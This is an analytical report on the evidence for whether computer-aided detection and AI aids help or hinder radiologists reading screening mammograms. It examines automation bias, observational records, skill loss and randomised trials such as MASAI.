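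Taylor and Potts concluded that there was better evidence for double reading with arbitration than for CAD. The detection figures alone are weak support for this. Double reading with arbitration had a statistically significant benefit and CAD did not, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The methods differ more clearly in recall, although the effect on recall varied considerably between studies.

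Some CAD studies count only the cancers that readers add after seeing the prompts, so their estimated gain can never fall below zero. Pooling these studies makes the estimate more precise, but it still cannot detect harm.

### Right answers that advice turned wrong

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt looked for this harm directly in *Automation bias* (2011). They included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved on people's reliance on automated advice. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a computer. She calls these changes "negative consultations", which correspond to hindered decisions.

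In four studies of text-based systems, answers changed from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, by Friedman and colleagues, 12% of answers changed from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, a net gain of 6 points. In another, by Westbrook and colleagues, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, a net gain of 21 points. Since 7% of answers in that study changed from right to wrong, about 28% must have changed from wrong to right. Answers changed from right to wrong at almost the same rate in both studies, but the net gain was more than three times as large in the study by Westbrook and colleagues.

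The denominator also matters. In Westbrook's study, 7% of all cases is about a quarter of the 29% that clinicians initially got right. Researchers who compare more and less able clinicians should report the result both as a share of all cases and as a share of initially correct cases.

Goddard did not pool these rates, because most of the papers reported them incidentally, from experiments that were not designed to control for other causes. She did pool four other studies that compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received none. Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, clinicians made errors in 54% of cases with wrong advice and 42% without it.

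This is evidence of harm when the advice is wrong, not of harm overall. If a system were wrong in 10% of cases, 12 extra errors per 100 of those cases would add 1.2 errors per 100 cases overall, and correct advice in the other cases could easily prevent more errors than that. But the studies rarely stated how often their systems were wrong. They also covered tasks such as checking drug orders, so the size of the effect may be different for mammograms.

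### Pooling the harm separately

A meta-analysis of average changes inherits whatever those averages hide. In the table below, readers in two invented studies are right on 80% of cases alone and 85% with an aid:

| | Aided decisions | Hindered decisions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 6% | 1% | +5 points |
| Study B | 20% | 15% | +5 points |

The pooled net effect is a gain of 5 points with no variation between the studies, although study B had fifteen times as many hindered decisions. Low heterogeneity therefore does not show that an aid is harmless, although high heterogeneity does suggest that its effect depends on the setting.

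Researchers cannot recover the missing figures from the usual data. Zhao and colleagues extracted the total true and false positives and negatives for each condition, not the paired decisions. Ranges are even less informative. *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* reports that the sensitivity of ten readers ranged from 51.0% to 94.5% without AI and from 54.1% to 93.8% with it. Either few or many changed decisions could produce these ranges.

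For a pooled estimate of harm, studies would have to publish a row for each reader and case, giving the true diagnosis, the aid's output and the reader's decisions with and without it. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

1. Take the decisions that were right without the aid, and calculate the share that were wrong with it. Do this separately for cancers and cancer-free cases, and for cases on which the aid was right and wrong.
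2. Calculate the uncertainty in each share, allowing for variation in both readers and cases.
3. Pool each share across studies, and do the same for wrong decisions that became right.
4. To predict the effect in a particular clinic, weight the pooled shares by how often its readers and its aid are right, alone and together.

The published counts from the British ImageChecker trial are detailed enough for a rough version of the first step. Readers lost about 6% of their correct decisions on cancers that the software had marked correctly and about 28% on the others, but the second group was much harder, so the gap is not all due to the software. Researchers could pool these percentages using a summary table from each study, but they would need the individual rows of data to compare cancers of similar difficulty, and repeated unaided readings to allow for chance.

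## Records from routine practice

A national screening programme produces more decisions in a month than most reader studies do in total, and its readers know that patients depend on their decisions. But routine records normally contain one decision per reader and mammogram, so they do not show what the reader would have decided without the aid. Some researchers have therefore asked readers to write down an opinion before they see the aid's output. Others have compared mammograms radiologists read with an aid to different mammograms they read without one.

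### Opinions before and after the advice

Radiologists at a breast centre in Plano, Texas, were among the first to record their opinions in this way. Over 12 months, they interpreted 12,860 screening mammograms without CAD and then immediately re-examined the areas CAD had marked. CancerNetwork reported that detection rose by 20% and that the centre's director, Timothy Freer, said no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate so much at once. Morton, Whaley and colleagues used the same order for 21,349 mammograms in *Screening mammograms*. Khoo and colleagues (2005) found a much smaller benefit in the British programme, where prompts raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points and adding a second reader raised it by 8.2.

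Freer's radiologists looked again only at the areas the computer had marked. This gave them little opportunity to reverse a decision to recall a patient, so the record could hardly show harm.

Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, let radiologists change their minds in both directions. At six South Korean hospitals, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, a breast specialist recorded an opinion that she could not alter later. The AI's marks and score then appeared, and she recorded another opinion and decided whether to recall the woman. In a separate simulation, which did not affect anyone's care, general radiologists read the same mammograms in the same way. The study covered 24,543 women:

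| | Before seeing the AI's output | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists: cancers recalled | 123 | 140 |
| Specialists: all recalls | 1,100 | 1,113 |
| General radiologists: cancers recalled | 95 | 120 |
| General radiologists: all recalls | 1,548 | 1,690 |

The specialists' recall total hardly moved, but many individual decisions did. For paired decisions with a small net change:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(number of changed decisions) / number of mammograms

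The published 95% interval for the change in the recall rate is −0.13 to +0.23 percentage points. This implies that about 510 decisions changed, with roughly 260 recalls added and 250 dropped.

Seventeen of the added recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer had been equally common among the dropped recalls, the specialists would have missed about 16 cancers, and the AI would have produced almost no net gain in cancers found. That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because the specialists dropped these recalls after looking again. But these women did not get the tests that would have shown whether they had cancer.

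In the same calculation for cancers, the published interval for the specialists matches 17 aided decisions and no hindered ones. The zero is largely due to the study design, since a specialist who changed her mind and did not recall a patient with cancer usually also prevented the cancer from being found. In the simulation, a general radiologist's decision could not hide a cancer, because the specialist's decision determined who had further tests. The interval for the general radiologists matches 28 aided decisions and three hindered ones.

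Chang and colleagues plan to link their records to the national cancer registry, which should reveal cancers among the women the specialists did not recall. Final results are due after 2026.

A reader who expects help may search less carefully from the start. The record shows that specialists found 140 cancers with the AI, 17 more than before they saw its advice. If they would have found 130 with no AI to fall back on, its true contribution was 10 cancers, not 17. If they would have found 145, they found five fewer because of the AI, although the record would still show a gain of 17. The record could also understate the AI's contribution, since radiologists may take extra care over a first opinion that researchers will analyse. Some of the 17 may also be due to the second look rather than the AI. To measure these effects, researchers need mammograms that radiologists read knowing that no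 help would follow.

### Clinics that adopted CAD

Clinics without an aid provide such readings. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded American network, links mammography records to cancer registries, so its researchers can also count cancers that surface after a negative mammogram. In 2007, they published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities had installed the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002:

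| Seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 additional recalls for each additional cancer found.

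The seven facilities that adopted CAD had younger patients with less dense breasts, and less experienced radiologists, than the other 36. Specificity was still lower with CAD after the researchers adjusted for these differences, the time since each woman's last mammogram and several features of the facilities. Comparing the seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD also controls for many fixed differences between facilities, but not for other changes that coincided with the arrival of CAD.

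Regression to the mean does not explain the result well. The seven facilities recalled 10.1% of women before they adopted CAD, compared with 11.2% at the others, so we might expect their rate to rise somewhat. But it rose to 13.2%, well above the rate at facilities that never used CAD. The pattern also persisted when the researchers left out each facility's first three months with the software.

It is less clear that the radiologists became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The adjusted analysis of all the facilities suggests that they did, since the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. But the raw figures from the seven facilities fit the simpler explanation that radiologists became more willing to recall patients. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the 2004 experiments, lowering the recall threshold enough to reduce specificity from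 90.2% to 87.2% would raise sensitivity to about 84.4%, which is almost exactly the sensitivity observed. With only 156 cancers after adoption, the interval for sensitivity runs from 77% to 89%, so these figures cannot rule out either explanation.

In contrast, when 24 radiologists at an American academic practice began using CAD, their recall rate stayed at 11.4% and their cancer detection rate barely changed. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) wrote that it was still uncertain whether CAD improved detection by community radiologists.

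### The same radiologists with and without CAD

In 2015, the consortium's researchers published a larger analysis of digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film. It covered 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of them. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.10, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of sensitivity with CAD to a slight gain.

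CAD no longer appeared to reduce specificity. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false prompts, or the switch from film to digital images may have contributed. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the 2015 results, which suggests that any learning happened early.

Of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD, 83% were non-Hispanic white, compared with 49% of those whose mammograms were read without it. They were also more likely to have had a mammogram about a year earlier (73% versus 58%). The interval since the last mammogram affects sensitivity, because a cancer that has had three years to grow is easier to see than one that has had only a year. The researchers adjusted for both differences, as well as for age, calendar year and registry. Data on breast density were missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD.

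The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is the strongest sign of harm in the American records, because differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain it.

However, this result depends on roughly 14 cancers. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 225 cancers at the overall cancer rate. They missed about 24 of them, and would have missed about 38 at the rate they missed cancers with CAD. Many of the radiologists used CAD at one site and not at another, so patients and equipment could also have differed, and clinics may have used CAD for harder mammograms. The researchers urged caution because the finding came from a subgroup. It is hard to reconcile with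 a 20% increase in detection, but it does not show that CAD makes radiologists miss cancers.

### When radiologists choose the cases

The German PRAIM study shows how easily selection can distort a comparison when readers decide when to use the aid. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram. Each radiologist could use an ordinary viewer or one with AI. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists submitted the report through the AI viewer.

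The software tagged mammograms that it classified as clearly normal. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net" that raised an alert only after the radiologist had read the mammogram and judged it normal.

Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that the normal tags appeared in the worklist before radiologists chose a viewer. Some radiologists read all the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had a better zoom function and made it easier to share marks with colleagues. As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal but only 53.3% in the control group, so the original analysis plan would no longer work.

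For the new analysis, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each mammogram's propensity score, which is its probability of being in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each mammogram in the AI group a weight of one minus its propensity score and each mammogram in the control group a weight equal to its score. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 80 out of 100 similar mammograms, those 80 would each get a weight of 0.2 and the other 20 a weight of 0.8, so each group would have a total weight of 16. Kinds of mammogram that nearly always went to the same group therefore have little influence on the result.

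| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were slightly lower. Before weighting, the gain in detection was less than half as large and recalls were 16% higher with AI. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

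The weighting may well be right, because some pairs of radiologists recall many more women than others. But the propensity score distinguishes only between mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and all the others. If a radiologist opened an untagged mammogram, saw something worrying and switched to the viewer with the better zoom, a likely cancer would move into the control group without affecting the score. This would make the AI look worse than it was. Radiologists may also have had unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference in detection shrank to 0.8%, but the interval of −9.9% to 11.6% is wide enough that considerable bias remains possible.

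The alerts provide more direct evidence of benefit. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged the woman anyway. The outcomes of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected will become clear only with longer follow-up.

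A look at the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal gives a hint of harm:

| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers detected | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers detected per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. The tag may have reassured them about faint cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, but clearly normal mammograms should take less time anyway. Radiologists may also have moved doubtful mammograms to the other viewer, which would have counted any cancers in them toward the control group. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Even if all 16 cancers reflected hindered decisions,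 they would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after an alert.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have harmed some of the women. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. Later diagnoses better show whether the extra detection matters. In the Swedish MASAI trial, women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed in the years after screening, according to ecancer.

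*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A change in the recall threshold would not improve both. But readers' workload also fell by a third, so the AI changed how reading was organised as well as what each reader saw, and these totals do not show how much each change contributed.

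### Watching readers at work

Eisemann and colleagues learned from talking to users, not from the records, that the radiologists habitually switched viewers. Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and other researchers had observed readers more systematically during the British work on the ImageChecker. According to Alberdi and colleagues, these researchers watched readers for about a month in total, both in the trial and in everyday screening. They filmed the sessions, asked readers to think aloud, and later discussed the difficult cases with them.

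The observers saw some readers use prompts to decide whether to recall patients. They also noticed that readers put a lot of effort into explaining the software's behaviour. A reader would identify a marked spot as overlapping shadows, say why the computer had probably marked it, and dismiss it.

A reader who understands why the software marks a harmless shadow can save time by not worrying about it. But a plausible explanation is not always correct. Alberdi and colleagues checked the trial data and found that some of the prompts readers had dismissed were on cancers. Readers also complained that the software failed to mark obvious features. They could learn from such failures not to rely on it, although a reader notices a missing prompt only if she has seen the feature herself.

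Observing readers as they think aloud can't show how often a habit changes a decision, and thinking aloud may make readers more deliberate than usual. Observation is most useful for checking what a record means. If a protocol requires readers to look at the films first but some glance at the prompts before forming an opinion, their "unaided" opinions in the log already include the computer's advice.

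### Skill loss

Years of working with an aid may change how well a reader performs without it, but every comparison so far treats unaided performance as a fixed standard. She might lose practice at searching an image, or a trainee might never learn the skill. An aid could also improve a reader's unaided performance by repeatedly pointing out features she used to overlook.

Suppose a reader's sensitivity is 75% alone and 80% with the aid when a clinic introduces it. Five years later, it is 70% alone and 78% with the aid. The measured benefit has grown from 5 points to 8, yet with the aid she finds a smaller share of cancers than she did at the start, and only 3 points more than she once found alone. A clinic that tracked only the difference would conclude that the aid was becoming more valuable.

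The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

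Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but skill loss is only one of the others. The study compared two periods, and the patients or working conditions may have changed between them. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, which could have left doctors more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have become used to the AI's help and searched less carefully on days without it, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

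The result may not carry over to mammography, where the reader studies a still image and can return to it. The consortium's 2015 data are weak evidence against large skill losses from CAD. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their mammograms, yet their unaided sensitivity was 89.6%, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings. But these radiologists may have been better to begin with, and the researchers did not follow their unaided performance over time. In AI-STREAM, no radiologist had used the AI program before, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase, so neither study can show the effects of years of use.

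### How a clinic could detect harm

A clinic that wants to know whether an aid harms its readers' decisions could record, for each reading, the reader's opinion before the advice, the aid's output, the final decision and the eventual outcome. It could then count how many decisions the advice improved and how many it made worse, and compare cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong. The outcome has to include cancers found between screens and at the next screen, so in England the count would take at least three years to complete.

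The clinic could get some of the answer sooner by sending a woman to arbitration whenever a reader first wanted to recall her but then decided against it. In AI-STREAM, specialists dropped recalls for about 1% of women. At that rate, a clinic that screens 100,000 women would have about 1,000 such cases to review, and some of the cancers among them would be found within weeks.

The log would still not show any harm from readers looking less carefully at first because they expect advice. To measure that harm, the clinic could withhold the aid on a random share of mammograms and tell readers beforehand. If their first opinions were less accurate on the mammograms where they expected help, that expectation would probably be the cause. If they weren't told, readers might take the missing prompts as reassurance. The choice must be random because radiologists who decide for themselves may use the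 aid more on some kinds of cases than on others, as they did in Germany.

Cancers are so rare that even a large clinic would learn little about the most important cases. Suppose it screens 100,000 women, 6 per 1,000 of whom have cancer, and the aid misses 10% of the cancers. Of the 600 cancers, 60 are cases in which the aid could mislead readers. If the clinic withholds the aid for half the women, there are about 30 such cancers in each group. With sensitivity near 50% on these difficult cancers, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

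1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.25

The measured difference would therefore be uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. The clinic could probably detect a loss as large as the 32 points that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers the AI had missed, but not one of 10 or 15 points. For other volumes and shares, the same formula gives:

| Women screened | Share read without the aid | Aid-missed cancers read with / without the aid | Margin of error |
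|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 30 / 30 | ±25 points |
| 100,000 | 10% | 54 / 6 | ±42 points |
| 640,000 | 50% | 192 / 192 | ±10 points |
| 2,150,000 | 50% | 645 / 645 | ±5.5 points |

The last row is roughly England's annual volume, so a national programme could learn from one year of screening what would take a single clinic more than twenty years. The aid's overall effect is easier to estimate because all 600 cancers count. With sensitivity around 80%, one clinic's margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

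If an aid finds one additional cancer per 1,000 women, as Eisemann and colleagues estimated, reading 50,000 mammograms without it would delay about 50 diagnoses. Reading 10,000 without it would delay about 10 but provide much less evidence about harm. A clinic could reasonably read the larger share without the aid for a limited period when it introduces the aid, while the benefit is still in doubt, and then keep a small unaided share to watch for skill loss. With 60 cancers a year in that small share, the estimate of unaided sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the clinic could detect only large changes.

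Alberdi and colleagues suggested slipping fictitious cases with wrong computer output into readers' normal work. They meant this to remind readers that the software makes errors, but it could also be used to measure how readers respond to those errors. A clinic would not have to wait for enough real missed cancers, but it would have to make the planted cases as difficult as the real ones and show some of the fictitious cases to readers without the aid for comparison.

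The aid may change before the clinic has enough data. During the 20 months of PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the software ten times and the AI models three times. Performance can also shift if the images change while the software stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran an AI system live in British screening services, the data differed from those in the earlier evaluation and they had to recalibrate the system's threshold. The log therefore needs to include the software version and threshold for every reading. Otherwise, a clinic that spends several years collecting enough cancer cases may end up with results averaged across different versions or thresholds.

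## Randomised trials in screening programmes

In the German records, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and Eisemann and colleagues could adjust only for the reasons they knew about. A randomised trial removes that choice by assigning mammograms at random to be read with or without an aid. The two groups will then contain similar numbers of faint cancers and dense breasts, whether or not anyone recorded them. Chance can still leave some imbalance, but the confidence interval allows for that.

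Randomisation makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but screening trials usually change several parts of the routine at once, and randomisation does not show which of them caused a difference.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

The English trial CADET II tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that researchers randomised 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. About 29,000 women therefore had their mammograms read both ways. The other two groups had about 1,000 women each, with perhaps eight cancers per group, so the trial's main results come from comparing two readings of the same mammograms.

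| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 199 of 227 (87.7%) | 198 of 227 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The difference in recall was statistically significant. At England's current volume, half a percentage point would mean about 11,000 more recalls a year.

The two methods detected almost the same number of cancers, but not always the same ones. The published p-value of 0.89 implies that roughly 50 to 57 of the 227 cancers were detected by only one method, split almost evenly between the two. It also implies that hardly any were missed by both, so the list probably leaves out cancers that neither method found. The true sensitivity of both was therefore probably lower than 87%.

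Although a single reader with CAD matched double reading, the trial cannot show whether CAD helped or harmed that reader, because no group had a single reader without CAD. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, quote an estimate from Taylor and Potts that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 13 in 29,000. On that estimate, a single reader without CAD would have found about 186 cancers, and CAD would account for the other 12 of the 198 found with it. But if these readers would have found 198 alone, CAD added nothing, and if they would have found 205, it did harm.

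### Cancers that surface later

A trial that follows women for long enough can count some of the cancers that an aid leads readers to dismiss, because they later appear as interval cancers. Detection rates omit dismissed cancers. Interval cancers also matter in their own right because they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

Some interval cancers grow after the screen, so not every one is a reader's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and class each as a true negative, a case with minimal signs or a false negative. According to Lång and Josefsson's group, about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs in retrospect.

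The interval cancer rate only partly reflects how well readers perform. Suppose a quarter of interval cancers were clearly visible at screening. If an aid increased the number of these misses by 40%, total interval cancers would rise by only 10%. Other missed cancers are found at the next screen and never count as interval cancers.

### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image system randomised each examination after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew her group. The sixteen radiologists who read for the trial did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

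In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of readers and what they saw. The cancers in this table come from an early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | AI output shown | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
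| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | Score | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Score and marks | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Score and marks | 208 |

Readers looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They also had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the AI was obviously wrong.

Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to lead readers to recall fewer healthy women, and high scores to lead them to dismiss fewer cancers. Most research on automation bias treats this influence on readers as a danger.

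The early analysis was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the result served as evidence that detection had not declined.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

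| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and cancer detection was 29% higher (95% interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so nearly all the extra recalls were of women with cancer.

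### Non-inferiority and its margin

When a trial finds no significant difference, the two methods may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers address this by deciding in advance the largest loss they would accept in return for some other advantage, called the margin. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

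MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. The control group had 93 interval cancers, so the margin corresponds to about 19 more among 53,000 women.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening passed. The interval is consistent with anything from an 18% increase to a 35% reduction, or from about 32 more interval cancers to 62 fewer per 100,000 women screened. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

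The pass was also narrow. A standard formula for the ratio of two rates reproduces the published interval. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.21, which is above 1.2, so the trial would have failed. With 93 in each group, the upper limit would have been about 1.33. Because there were so few interval cancers, AI-supported screening could pass only if its interval cancer rate in this sample was about a tenth lower than that of double reading. It therefore matters little which side of 1.2 the limit fell on, and the interval is more informative than the pass-or-fail result.

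The formula uses only the numbers of women and cancers, so the interval allows for a different sample of women but not for a different set of 16 radiologists.

### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. It was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the control group. The control group's figure is not unusually low, since *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports 69.9–71.7% for the German programme, which also uses two readers.

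But two randomised groups of almost the same size should contain about the same number of cancers, and the AI group had 65 more. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. More likely, AI-supported reading found some cancers that would not otherwise have surfaced during the two years of follow-up. If all 65 were of this kind, readers in the AI group found 273 of the 355 cancers that would have surfaced anyway, or 76.9%. The gain would then be 3 percentage points instead of almost 7.

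Finding those 65 cancers early could be a large benefit or none, depending on whether they would ever have harmed the women. The types of cancer are fairly encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers detected, 53 were invasive and mostly small, and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to progress. The next screening round will be a better test, because cancers found early in one round should not appear in the next.

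Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group: 75 against 89 that were invasive, 38 against 48 that were larger or more advanced, and 43 against 59 that were outside the least aggressive subtype. They present these figures as descriptive. Even a gap as large as the last, the largest of the three, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

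### Several changes at once

Most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of the two used in the control group. Readers in the AI group also saw a risk score, some saw marks, and they had instructions to recall women with the highest scores. Dropping the second reader probably misses a few cancers, so the AI's output and the recall instruction presumably more than made up for this. But MASAI tested all these changes together, so its totals don't show how much, if anything, the marks contributed.

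The randomised trials also cannot show which decisions the computer's advice made worse, because each mammogram was in only one of the groups. The 76 additional cancers could, for example, be the net result of 126 extra cancers found and 50 missed because of the advice.

Lång and colleagues argue that the AI output did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, since the false-positive rate was unchanged. But that rate covers only mistakes about women without cancer, and it could have stayed the same if the scores reduced false positives among women with low scores and increased them among women with high ones. If a low score led a reader to dismiss a visible cancer, the error would appear among the interval cancers, where the data are still compatible with an increase of 18%.

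Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms to study how AI influences radiologists. The software's score depends only on the images, so women who score 10 in one group are comparable to women who score 10 in the other. Two readers examined these women's mammograms in both groups, so a difference in sensitivity would reflect the AI's output together with the instruction to recall, not the number of readers.

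For women with low scores, the number of readers did differ. Comparing the single reader in the AI group with the first of the two control readers would largely avoid this problem, because both decided without a colleague's opinion. However, the control reader knew a colleague would check her work, which may have made her less careful. Cancers are also rare at low scores. The early analysis found only six among 30,464 women, so even with the interval cancers added, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

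### Randomising the marks

A trial could isolate the effect of the marks by randomising their display within an AI group:

1. The software scores every mammogram, and the same sorting rule decides whether it gets one reader or two.
2. If the software has marks to show, a computer decides at random whether readers will see them. It stores the marks in either case.
3. Readers record a decision before any marks appear. If marks then appear, they record another.
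4. The researchers follow all the women until after the next screening round.
5. They compare sensitivity with and without the marks, separately for cancers that the software marked correctly and cancers that it did not.

The software stores the marks it does not display, so the researchers know which cancers it got wrong in each group. Lower sensitivity for those cancers in the group whose readers saw the marks would be evidence that the marks cause harm, and chance differences between women would not explain it. The paired decisions from step 3 would show how many opinions changed in each direction. MASAI's readers already looked at the images before the marks appeared, so a similar trial would mainly need to record that first opinion. The researchers could also hide the scores at random to test their effect.

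A trial that hid the AI's marks for half of the women with high scores would have to be large. Judging by the early analysis, about 330 of the 338 cancers detected in MASAI's AI group probably had scores of 8 or more. Retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues suggest that about 40 interval cancers also had high scores. If the marks had been hidden for half of these 370 women, the difference in sensitivity would have had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. To reduce that to 3 points, the researchers would need an AI group of about 240,000 women. Effects on wrongly marked cancers alone would be even harder to measure.

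### The case for judging the whole programme

Some researchers would reply that outcomes for the whole programme are what count. In *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Lång calls interval cancers "a very good measure" of screening's effectiveness and says they stand in for deaths, which take a long time to evaluate. In the 2026 paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel acknowledges that the fall in interval cancers was not significant but considers that MASAI's results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in screening.

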